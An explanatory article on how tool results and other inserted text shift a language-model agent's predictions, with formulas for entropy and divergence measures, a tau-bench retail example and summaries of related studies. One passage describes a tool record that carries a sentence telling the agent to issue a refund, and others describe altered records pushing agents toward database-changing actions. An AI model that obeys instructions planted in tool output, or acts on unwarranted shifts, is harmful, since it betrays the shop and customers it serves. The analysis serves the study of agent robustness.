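# How tool results and other inserted text shift a language-model agent's predictions

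## What is inserted text, and in what sense does it shift a model's distribution?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model and outside tools, such as a database, a web search or a code interpreter, to carry out a task. The model writes a request to a tool, the program runs the request and adds the answer to the text the model works from, and the model continues writing. The model generated part of that text, and users, tools, files and web pages supplied the rest, which is the inserted text. Inserted text changes what the model is likely to write next. Usually that is the purpose of calling a tool, but sometimes it leads the agent to make mistakes.

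### How an agent writes and receives text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The model computes each distribution from all the text so far, called its context, whether or not it generated that text.

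Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast, fixed collection of text. In post-training, it learns to answer as an assistant from sample answers, preference judgments or rewards for success at tasks. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model never receives its own output as input during pretraining, and that post-training typically adjusts the model only on the assistant's part of the text.

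An agent samples from a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent that runs on a user's own computer. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, then samples from the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and samples again. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so earlier tool results stay in the context unless the program condenses the conversation to save space.

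Sampling stops when a model calls a tool and resumes after the tool's output is inserted. In OpenAI's documented format for its gpt-oss models, the model ends a tool call with a special token, which signals the software running the model to stop sampling. The software then adds a message containing the tool's name and output, followed by the marker that opens the next assistant message, and resumes sampling with the complete text as context.

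Generation has to stop where the result belongs because the model has a next-token distribution there too. If sampling continued, the model would write a plausible result of its own. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train models to solve mathematics problems with code. To prevent this, they halt generation after each complete code block and append the interpreter's real output. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) found stop tokens unreliable in a similar setting because a model may not emit the token as soon as it finishes its code. Their software instead looks for a complete, well-formed code block.

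The following transcript of a retail agent illustrates the pattern. The order record comes from the database of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of simulated customer service in which an agent looks up and changes orders under a written store policy. The record is shortened to the relevant fields, and the request is invented.

| Part of the context | What it holds | Origin of the tokens |
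|---|---|---|
| Policy and tool descriptions | Among other rules: the agent may modify an order only if its status is "pending", and must check the status first | Inserted (developer) |
| Request | James Li, whose identity the agent has already confirmed, wants the office chair in order #W2611340 in red instead of black | Inserted (customer) |
| Tool call | `get_order_details(order_id="#W2611340")` | Own |
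| Tool result | `{"order_id": "#W2611340", … "status": "processed", …}` | Inserted (database) |
| Next step | Another tool call, or a reply to the customer | Own, still to come |

The labels depend on who produced a token, not on where its information came from. The order number in the tool call counts as the model's own text, even though the model copied it from the customer, while the same number in the tool result is inserted text.

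What the agent should do next depends on one word in the record. The policy does not allow changes to a "processed" order, so the agent should explain this to the customer or hand the case to a human colleague. If the word were "pending" instead, the agent would have reason to look up which chairs are in stock, list the proposed change and ask the customer to confirm it.

### On-policy and off-policy text

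In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, a policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. For a language model, each action is choosing a token, and the policy is the next-token distribution. Text is on-policy if the model sampled it in the context where it now appears, and off-policy if it came from another source or another context. In the retail transcript, the tool call is on-policy, while the store policy, the request and the order record are off-policy.

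Text that a model wrote can still be off-policy when someone moves it to a different context. G. and Lindsey asked a model to describe haggis, and it produced the opening "Haggis is". They then placed those words at the start of the model's answer to a request to think of some food. There the words were a prefill, which is text that someone else puts into the model's turn. Tool outputs, retrieved documents and file contents are more clearly off-policy, because they don't have to come from any version of the model.

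Generated text usually has low surprisal under the model that generated it, because sampling draws likely tokens more often than unlikely ones. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so more likely tokens have lower surprisal. The average surprisal of a sampled token equals the entropy of the distribution it came from, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. This entropy is often very low for post-trained models in conversation. G. and Lindsey measured a median of 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat replies, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for a typical sampled token.

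No such rule ties a tool result to the model's expectations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in the retail transcript gives "pending" a probability of 90% and "processed" 10% when the record reaches the status field. If the model filled in the field itself, the average surprisal would be 0.33 nats. But the database entry does not depend on those percentages. It is "processed", which has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, and repeating the lookup would return the same value every time.

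A model's own text still contains some surprises, because sampling occasionally draws an improbable token. Much of any tool result is also easy to predict, because field names are fixed and order numbers or addresses repeat earlier parts of the conversation. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested the predictability of 53 authentic order records from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using the small model Qwen3-8B. Every record was more predictable with the preceding conversation in the context than with the tool's description alone.

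### Three meanings of "distribution shift"

Researchers use "distribution shift" and "distributional drift" for at least three different things, sometimes within one paragraph.

Inserted text is often called out of distribution because its tokens are improbable under the model. Xue and colleagues use this sense when they describe interpreter output as lying outside the model's learned distribution, and the token probabilities they plot for one mathematics problem do drop very low in the early tool results. Surprisal measures this property of the input, and one can compute it by running the model over a fixed text without generating any text in response.

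A response shift is a change in what the model is likely to write after the insertion, whether that is the next token or, for an agent, the next action. Xu and colleagues compute the probability of 17 possible actions (calls to 16 tools and a reply to the customer), then compute it again with a different tool result in the same place. This kind of comparison is necessary because comparing the distributions just before and just after the order record would reveal little. The model is predicting a database record at the first point and a decision at the second. In the retail transcript, the informative comparison replaces "processed" with "pending" and keeps everything else the same.

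Drift is shift that accumulates over several turns. Text that the model writes after one insertion becomes context for what it writes after the next, so a disturbance can grow from turn to turn. In the example that Xue and colleagues plot, the model's own tokens have high probability in the first turn, the second and third turns contain stretches of improbable tokens, and the fourth is nonsense. This is a single trajectory, so it doesn't show how common drift is. Bai and colleagues also describe shifts that build up as a model uses its tools more often, and both groups connect the build-up with unstable reinforcement learning.

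Inserted text can have high surprisal but cause little response shift. The full record of order #W2611340 includes a twelve-digit tracking number. If the digits are random, they can't be predicted from the context and carry about 28 nats of surprisal, far more than the status field. Yet the agent should do the same thing whatever the digits are. Itti and Baldi made a similar point about people watching random static on a television, an example taken up in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. Each frame is an improbable pattern of pixels, but one more frame hardly alters what the viewer expects next. They proposed measuring surprise by the change in the observer's beliefs, which is closer to response shift than to surprisal.

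Conversely, Xu and colleagues falsified single fields in order records, such as the status, and found that some of these changes barely affected the likelihood of the text but still made the agent more likely to call tools that alter the database. Such errors are harder to catch by looking for improbable tool results.

### Warranted and unwarranted shift

An agent whose action probabilities were the same after "pending" as after "processed" would be ignoring the order record it had looked up. A large response shift can therefore be correct, and the size of a shift alone does not show a fault. A shift is warranted if the result justifies it, given the task, the rules and the rest of the context. It is unwarranted if it goes beyond what the result justifies or conflicts with it. A model also makes an error if it fails to shift when the result justifies a shift.

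Inserted text can fail to shift an agent's predictions, and this is easy to overlook because nothing visibly happens. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by planting complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday digital chores through simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task. gpt-oss-120b had this documentation in its context in 97.54% of attempts but called the command in only 0.53%. Its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the planted solution in 79 to 81% of runs and used it in 37 to 50%.

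A file labelled as the solution may look like an invitation to cheat, so a model might leave it alone because of its training. The experiment also counts actions rather than probabilities, so it would miss a shift too small to change the action. Still, a gap of 97 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the assumption that agents generally act on what their tools return.

A transcript published by Yao and colleagues contains a less obvious example. A customer wanted to exchange two items from a delivered order. The agent, running on GPT-4o, exchanged the first, and the tool returned an updated record with the status "exchange requested". The agent then attempted the second exchange, received an error because the order no longer counted as delivered, and passed the case to a human with a note that still gave the status as "delivered". Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's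 neglect of a rule that allows one exchange per order. The note also suggests that the older status still influenced the model's output after a newer tool result had replaced it.

Shifts in the wrong direction are harder to define because the shape of a distribution does not reveal them. A bad result may concentrate an agent's probability on one action, and Xu and colleagues caution that this can mean either a confident retry, which may be appropriate, or false confidence in a wrong course. Telling the two apart requires looking at which action gained the probability. It also matters whether the inserted text contains evidence or instructions. A tool result is evidence about the state of an order, but it has little authority to instruct the agent. OpenAI ranks tool messages below system, developer, user and assistant messages when instructions conflict. An agent that reads the status "processed"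 should therefore refuse to change the chair, but it should not issue a refund just because a sentence in the same record tells it to.

A shift can also be warranted when the text that caused it is false. Suppose a database fault changed "processed" to "pending" in James Li's record. If nothing else in the context contradicted the record, a shift towards changing the order would be a reasonable response to a false report, and the error would lie in the tool. If the customer had already mentioned that the parcel was on its way, the same shift would disregard evidence the agent had, and it would be better to check again. The retail setting is convenient for studying such cases because its policy links each status to the actions it permits, so a researcher can say in advance which way the probabilities should move. There is no such rule when an agent reads a long web page or an unfamiliar code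 file, so researchers may disagree about what shift the text warranted.

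## How is the shift measured?

The order record from the retail transcript gives a small example. Suppose James Li insists that order #W2611340 is still open, and he has already confirmed the change he wants. The agent can read the order again, reply to him or modify the order. The true record, with the status "processed", contradicts his claim, so the agent will most likely read the order again to make sure. If a database fault has changed the status to "pending", the record matches his claim, and the agent will most likely make the change. The probabilities below are invented.

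| Next action | After the true record (P) | After the altered record (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order again | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Reply to the customer | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Modify the order | 0.02 | 0.90 |

To say how large the fault's effect is, a researcher has to reduce these two columns to a single number. Several formulas do this, and the choice of formula can change which of two shifts counts as larger.

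### Surprisal and entropy

For any outcome a, whether a token or an action, surprisal is

s(a) = −log P(a)

After the true record, the surprisal is 0.11 nats for reading the order again and 3.91 nats for modifying it. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the model's probability for the text is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Surprisal depends only on the tokens that occurred, so it doesn't show how the model divided the remaining probability among the alternatives.

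Entropy averages these surprisals, weighting each by its probability:

H(P) = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

Entropy is a sum with one term for each possible action. For the true record, it is 0.095 + 0.202 + 0.078, or about 0.375 nats. The maximum for three actions is 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. The altered record gives the same terms in a different order, so its entropy is also about 0.375 nats. The change in entropy is therefore zero, even though the agent has gone from checking the order to changing it.

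Entropy depends on the list of probabilities and ignores which action each one belongs to. The difference in entropy before and after a tool result shows whether the agent became more or less decided. If entropy changed, the distribution must have changed, but entropy can stay the same even if the agent's preferences completely reverse. Because entropy is not a divergence, a study that reports only entropy before and after a tool result can miss the most serious errors.

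### Divergences

A divergence compares two distributions outcome by outcome. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between them:

D(P ∥ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

A log-ratio is also a difference between two surprisals. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to detect AI-written text. The same model scores every token of a passage twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few tokens. The earlier text may make the actual token more or less likely. The average gain in log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the full context, equals the KL divergence.

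In the retail example, the log-ratios for the three actions are +3.81, 0 and −3.81, and their average weighted by P is a KL divergence of about 3.35 nats. A researcher who sampled one action after the true record and happened to draw the rare modification would get −3.81 instead. A single token or action is therefore a poor estimate of the shift. The expected size of the shift also varies by position, and Tang and colleagues improved their detector of AI-written text by subtracting the expected gain at each position. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a random AI-written text above a random human-written one, rose by 33 to 36 percentage points on three benchmarks.

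KL divergence usually changes when the two distributions are swapped. D(Q ∥ P) is also 3.35 nats here, but only because Q is P with two entries exchanged. Suppose a third version of the record has no status at all, giving the agent probabilities R = (0.50, 0.08, 0.42). D(P ∥ R) is 0.47 nats, while D(R ∥ P) is 0.98. The second is larger because it weights each log-ratio by R, and modifying the order is common under R but rare under P. For a researcher worried about rare actions becoming common, it is therefore better to put first the distribution that follows the suspect result. KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it is infinite whenever the second distribution gives zero probability to an action the first one allows.

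The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both complications by comparing each distribution with their average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ∥ M) + ½ D(Q ∥ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

For the true and altered records, M is (0.46, 0.08, 0.46) and the divergence is 0.54 nats. Its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when the two distributions have no outcome in common. If a coin toss decided which record the agent received, an observer who saw only the agent's next action would learn 0.54 nats about the toss on average. Because the divergence has an upper limit, moving two distributions further apart barely changes it once they hardly overlap. Its value is therefore nearly the same whether an action has become a thousand or a million times less likely.

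Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Total variation is the largest change in probability for any action or group of actions, which makes it the easiest of the measures to explain to someone who runs a shop. It can't exceed 1. In the example it is 0.88, so no event that depends only on the agent's next action can become more than 88 percentage points more or less likely. But total variation doesn't reflect ratios. An increase from 0.1% to 4% counts the same as one from 50% to 53.9%, even if the shop cannot undo the action.

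| Measure (in nats, except total variation) | True record against altered record | True record against record without a status | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy | 0 | +0.54 | 1.10 |
| KL divergence, true record first | 3.35 | 0.47 | None |
| KL divergence, true record second | 3.35 | 0.98 | None |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1 |

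By entropy, the missing status has the larger effect. Every divergence ranks the false status higher.

None of these measures shows whether a shift went in the right direction. If the shop repaired its database and the agent went back from modifying to checking, every number in the second column would be the same. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measure size and direction separately. They gave models conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, then asked for five film recommendations. They measured size as the distance in meaning between the plot summaries of these films and those of films recommended after a neutral conversation. They measured direction as the change in the share of films that a second model, GPT-4o, associated with the user's group. A list can score high on the size measure without becoming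 more stereotyped. For an agent under a written policy, the equivalent measure of direction is the change in probability of the actions the policy forbids.

### What to compare the result with

A divergence needs a second distribution, and the choice of comparison decides what the number means. The most obvious choice is the same context without the inserted text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, define this measure for retrieval, where software looks up a document and adds it to the model's context. At each step t of the answer they compute

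KLₜ = D( p(· | c, q, earlier answer tokens) ∥ p(· | q, earlier answer tokens) )

where c is the document, q is the question, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. The earlier answer tokens are the same on both sides, so only the document differs. The question this answers is how much the document's presence changes the model's prediction at that step.

A small value may mean either that the model ignored the document or that it already expected what the document says. Yu and colleagues studied the second possibility, because a model that has memorised a document can write an answer that looks as if it came from the context. They tested nine models on 250 short Wikipedia passages each, half old enough to have probably been in the training data and half probably too recent. Two features of the model's output, the per-step KL divergence and the distance in meaning between the answers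 with and without the passage, hardly separated the two groups (mean AUC 0.579, where 0.5 is chance). A method that mainly used the model's internal activations reached 0.836.

This is a limited test of the per-step measure. The appendix describes five summaries of it (mean, maximum, variance, an early and late split, and trend) but then counts only one feature, so it is unclear how much of the step-by-step pattern the classifier received. As the paper acknowledges, knowing whether a passage was in the training data also doesn't establish whether the model relied on memory in a given answer. A small value also remains ambiguous, including for agents. If an agent looks up an order that the customer has already described correctly, divergence should be low even when the agent reads the record properly.

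Large values are also ambiguous, because deleting text changes more than the information available to the model. If a researcher removes an order record, the context contains a tool call with no answer, which may be rare in the model's training data, and all the later text moves to a different position. Part of the divergence may come from the broken format. Yan and colleagues faced a similar problem, since any conversation can change what a model recommends. They compared each conversation containing hints with a neutral one on the same topics and with the same number of turns. When they combined two kinds of hint, they also built control conversations that replaced one kind with neutral remarks and kept the amount of the other the same. A comparable control for an agent would be a well-formed tool result of similar length that is irrelevant to the decision.

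Comparing a true result with an altered one controls for most of this, because the format, length and position stay nearly constant. Xu and colleagues did this with their order records, and the retail example does the same. The divergence then measures the agent's sensitivity to the altered field. It does not measure what the whole record contributed. If the agent would have modified the order whatever its status, the divergence is zero, even if the agent used the address and item numbers in the same record. An altered field can also conflict with other fields. Order #W2611340 has a tracking number, which may look odd on a "pending" order, and some of the shift would then be a response to that conflict.

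Other experiments keep the inserted text constant and change what surrounds it. They can test, for example, whether a tool result fits the conversation before it, or whether a model responds differently when the same words appear in another speaker's turn.

### Removing text and sampling again

The comparisons so far assume that the researcher can read the model's probabilities. When that is impossible, or when the next action follows a long stretch of reasoning, researchers can instead let the agent continue many times from each context and compare what it does. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, used this method to test whether agents need all the text they write. They had a language model mark seemingly superfluous passages in agents' transcripts, such as a plan repeated before every step. They then deleted these passages from the agent's earlier reasoning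 and checked whether its next action changed. The deleted text was the agent's own, but the same procedure would work for tool results.

The agent ran on Kimi-K3, whose reasoning is fully visible. For each turn they tested, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from the original context and 16 from the shortened one. An action was the tool call with its arguments, or the visible reply if the agent called no tool. The distance d between two actions was the Jaccard distance, which is the share of distinct tokens appearing in only one of the two, out of all the distinct tokens in either. They compared the two groups of actions A and B by their energy distance:

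E(A, B) = 2 × (mean d between the groups) − (mean d within A) − (mean d within B)

Actions vary from sample to sample even when the context is the same, and the last two terms subtract this variation. If any two different actions had a distance of 1, the energy distance between the true and altered records in the retail example would be about 1.55, out of a maximum of 2.

To decide whether a turn had changed, they shuffled the 32 actions between the two groups 2,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups were at least as far apart as the original ones. They counted a turn as changed if this happened in fewer than 5% of the shuffles.

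| Text deleted from earlier reasoning | Changed turns, SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Changed turns, MCP-Atlas (general tool use) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| All reasoning | 25.0% | 37.9% |

A test with this threshold can flag about 5% of turns even when nothing has changed, so 3.0% is no evidence that the deletion affected any particular turn. Combining all turns did reveal an effect on SWE-bench Verified (p = 0.007), but it was only 1.8% as large as the ordinary variation between samples. The 10.5% on MCP-Atlas is stronger evidence of an effect, but the marked passages may have been a larger share of the text there. In a related experiment by Zeng and colleagues, deletions removed 32 to 48% of what the model had written on MCP-Atlas, compared with 14 to 20% on SWE-bench Verified. Deleting a random selection of the same length would have helped to separate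 the effect of the kind of text deleted from the effect of the amount.

Sixteen samples are enough to detect a reversal like the one in the retail example, but not a rare action. If the agent modifies the order 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of the 16 samples does so. If an altered record raised the probability to 10%, the expected count would rise from 0.3 to 1.6, which is hard to distinguish from chance. An unchanged turn therefore means that the test detected no large shift, but a dangerous action may still have become several times more likely.

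In the related experiment, the agent resumed the task after the deletion and was scored on whether it solved it. When the deletion came a quarter of the way through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 81.7% with and without it, but three tasks went from solved to unsolved and three went the other way. Some of these changes are probably chance, since an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks on every run, but an unchanged success rate doesn't mean unchanged behaviour. On MCP-Atlas, deletions after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%, with nine tasks lost and none gained.

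The shift can also be measured beyond the next action. *FOCUS* (Dixit, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) aims to shorten an agent's history without changing its decisions. It defines the value of a past step (reasoning, action and tool result) as the divergence between the agent's predicted future with and without that step. Computing this exactly would require the probabilities of whole future trajectories, so a smaller model instead writes several rough plans for the rest of the task and lists the past steps each plan depends on. A step's score is the fraction of plans that cite it. Dixit and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, dropping rarely cited steps can change the future only slightly. However, the score relies on the smaller model's report of which steps its plans depend on, and doesn't measure what happens when a step is removed.

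Removing steps one at a time can also miss the effect of repeated text. If the agent has read the same order twice, deleting either copy leaves the other in place, so neither appears to affect the next action, even though deleting both could change it completely.

### Averages, cut-offs and text length

After choosing a measure and a comparison, a researcher usually has one divergence for each token position and wants a single number. The mean is a natural choice, but it can hide a large shift at an important token. For example, if a 200-token response has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.54 nats at the token that decides between two tools and zero everywhere else, the mean is only 0.0027 nats.

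A shift can be concentrated at a small fraction of positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The study computed the original and trained models' next-token distributions at every position in solutions the trained models had written. One trained version, DAPO, had near-zero Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original at more than 83% of positions. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with stricter limits on change, and its figure exceeded 98%. These results show that a model's ability can change a lot even when the average shift is tiny. However, the shifts came from training, with the context held constant, and a tool result might spread its effects differently.

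To test how much the few divergent positions mattered, Meng and colleagues let the original model write solutions and used SimpleRL's tokens only where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from about 8% to over 25%, matching SimpleRL. In the opposite experiment, inserting a similarly small share of the original model's tokens into SimpleRL's solutions lowered accuracy to about 8%. The substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader.

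It is therefore better to report the maximum or upper percentiles alongside the mean, or to measure at the position where the agent commits to an action. Selecting positions by entropy is riskier. With DAPO, large shifts occurred both where the original model was confident and where it was unsure, so a study restricted to uncertain positions would have missed some of them.

Discarding improbable tokens causes another problem. A vocabulary can contain over a hundred thousand tokens, and storing all their probabilities at every position takes a lot of memory. Many programs also sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, which is called top-p sampling. With a total of 0.95, the true record in the retail example would leave only reading and replying, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, and the altered record would leave only modifying and replying.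 The KL divergence between these shortened distributions is infinite, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.54 to 0.64 nats. Meng and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring Jensen–Shannon, along with its symmetry and upper limit. They report that their main finding held for several cut-offs and for estimates of the full distributions.

A cut-off can also make a shift disappear. Suppose an altered record raises the probability of modifying the order from 0.1% to 4%, while the probability of reading again stays above 90%. The same cut-off removes the modification from both distributions, and the divergence between the truncated distributions is close to zero. This is appropriate if the agent samples with that cut-off, because it would never modify the order in either case. If it samples from the full distribution, the measurement misses a fortyfold increase in the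 probability of a mistake.

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it grows with the length of the text. With an average shift of 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token reply has a total of 0.5 nats and a 500-token reply has 5. Dividing by the length makes replies comparable, but large shifts at a few tokens are again diluted in the average. The length of the inserted text can also mislead. A researcher who compares a one-line error message with a 3,000-word log varies both length and content, so either could explain a difference in the shift.

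### Fixed texts and live actions

Meng and colleagues compared their models by teacher forcing, which means feeding a model a fixed text and reading its predictions at each position without letting it write. Both distributions at a position then follow exactly the same words, apart from whatever the researcher varied. This makes the comparison precise and cheap, but the result depends on who wrote the fixed text. In the sum for whole texts, the average at each token runs over beginnings drawn from the first distribution:

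D(P ∥ Q) for whole texts = Σₜ (average, over beginnings written under P, of the KL divergence at token t)

Texts written after the true record can be used to estimate D(P ∥ Q), and texts written after the altered record can be used to estimate D(Q ∥ P). A text by a third party cannot be used to estimate either.

Teacher forcing can also make a shift appear to fade. For example, the fixed reply might be "Your order has already been processed, so I can't change it." The model would rarely begin this way after the altered record, so the divergence at the early words is large. Once the text reaches "so I can't", the word "change" is likely after either record, because the reply has already said that the order was processed. The low divergence at the end results from the forced beginning. If the model were writing freely after the altered record, it would be modifying the order.

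Live generation captures these consequences, as with the token replacements on AIME. But two continuations soon contain different words, so researchers can no longer compare them position by position. They have to compare whole texts, actions or outcomes, and they need many samples to separate the effect from ordinary variation.

For an agent, the shift in the distribution over actions usually matters most, and it can differ greatly from the shift over tokens. If inserted text changes the start of a reply from "Unfortunately" to "I'm sorry" but the agent still refuses the change, the first token can shift a lot while the action stays the same. Conversely, if every tool call begins with the same formatting tokens, the first position shows no shift even when the agent is about to call a different tool. Grouping responses by the action they produce can never increase the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon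 divergence or total variation. A small divergence between the distributions over complete responses therefore guarantees a small one between actions, but a large divergence between responses can occur with or without a change in the actions.

The probability of a particular tool call is the product of its token probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 95%, a 10-token call has a probability of about 60% and a 40-token call about 13%. Ranking actions by these products therefore favours short calls. The probability that the agent will refuse a request is harder to compute, because it is a sum over every possible wording of a refusal. If the model reasons before it acts, the sum also includes every line of reasoning it might have written. The practical options are to estimate the probability by sampling, as Zeng and colleagues did, or to score a short list of tool names at a point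 where the model must choose one.

Even then, the researcher must decide which actions count as the same. If the researcher compares only tool names, two calls that modify the order count as identical, even if one sends James Li a red chair and the other a blue one. If the two calls share 20 distinct tokens and each has one that the other lacks, the Jaccard distance between them is only 0.09. Two polite refusals with little wording in common could be several times further apart.

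## Do models respond differently to their own text and to text from elsewhere?

An agent that looks up James Li's order and reads "processed" learns something about the order. It learns nothing about the order by writing "your order is still open" without looking, because the database had no influence on that sentence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model that both predicts text and acts on its predictions should treat its observations, but not its own actions, as evidence about hidden facts. A model trained only to predict sequences can easily break this rule.

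### Why a model's own actions are not evidence

The main example is a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens a box. A model learns to predict the game from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In the original version, the expert always opens the box with the prize. Suppose instead that the expert does so 90% of the time.

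The model learns from the recordings that experts open each box half the time and find the prize in 90% of games. These predictions are correct as long as an expert is playing. When the model plays, it has no information about the prize, so it samples a box at random. If it still predicts as it did for the expert, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding the prize. The correct probability is 0.5, because a random choice reveals nothing about the boxes.

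| | Model treats its choice as evidence | Model treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of the prize | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Surprisal if it finds the prize | 0.11 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Surprisal if it finds the frog | 2.30 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Average surprisal over many games | 1.20 nats | 0.69 nats |

An intervention is an action that someone sets from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. The two ways of updating on a game differ in one factor:

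Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) marks the action as an intervention. The factor P(a | θ) reflects how strongly an expert's choice points to the prize, so it belongs in the calculation only when an expert, rather than the model, chose the box. Both formulas keep the last factor, so the model can still learn from the results of its actions. If it finds the frog, both formulas imply that the prize is in the other box.

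Results are often inconclusive, and then a model that mistakes its own actions for evidence can persist in an error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model treats its own pulls as evidence, as if the expert had made them. Each pull then multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, compared with any other arm, by six. A loss divides those odds by three, so even a losing pull doubles them. In one of the three simulated runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions instead, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

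A language model's actions are the tokens it generates. Suppose a shop trains a model on chat logs from human staff who could see each order's status on a second screen, and the logs don't include that status. The staff offered changes mostly when an order was open, so in the logs the words "I can change that for you" are good evidence of an open order. If the model generates these words before checking the status, it may treat its own guess as evidence and continue the chat as if the order were open.

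The error disappears if no hidden factor influenced the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues add that it should be negligible if the observations reveal enough about the hidden factor. In the retail example, once the agent looks up the order and sees its status, the offer adds no information about the status, no matter who made it. Other facts, such as what the customer really wants, may stay hidden, so a tool call removes the error only for the facts it returns.

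Ortega and colleagues propose training the error away by letting the model act while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows the right action. The model's own action stays in the context, but the training moves its predictions towards the expert's action. Recordings of the expert alone are not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after one of the model's mistakes. This argument applies to models trained only to imitate. Today's agents have usually also been rewarded for the results of their own actions, which may discourage groundless confidence, so we can't use the argument to predict how often they make the error.

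A model can follow the rule only if it can tell its own tokens from other tokens, but it keeps no separate record of which ones it sampled. Any difference in how it responds to the two must therefore come from something in the text, such as the markers that label each speaker's turn, the wording, or how well the words fit what came before.

### Models reading each other's answers

To test whether authorship matters, G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder and lightning. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families and had 27 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers then gave each model all five sets of answers, presented as its own turns, and averaged the entropy of its predictions over the tokens. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers.

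Each comparison is within a single reader, so the result would not be explained by some models being more confident than others about any text. It would also not be explained by some answers being easier for every model to predict, because the same author's answers would then have had the lowest entropy for all five readers.

G. and Lindsey also gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the answers in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn, so both the wording and the role mattered. The base model (the same model before post-training) had nearly the same entropy on its chat version's answers as on other models' answers.

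Comparing the model's own chat replies with ordinary web pages gives a much larger gap, with a median entropy of 0.02 nats on the replies and 1.74 nats on the web pages. But web pages also differ from chat replies in subject, style and format, so the cross-reading results are a better estimate of the effect of authorship.

That effect grew with model size. G. and Lindsey tested eleven chat models in four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, the models' entropy was about the same on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. At about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. Each class contained only two or three models, mostly from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the trend.

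OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, made it possible to study training more directly because its developers published a version from each stage. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. Direct preference optimisation then made the better of two given answers more likely relative to the worse one, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed a program's checks.

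| Version of OLMo-3 | Entropy on own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, user's turn or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on other text | About the same as on other text |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference optimisation | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

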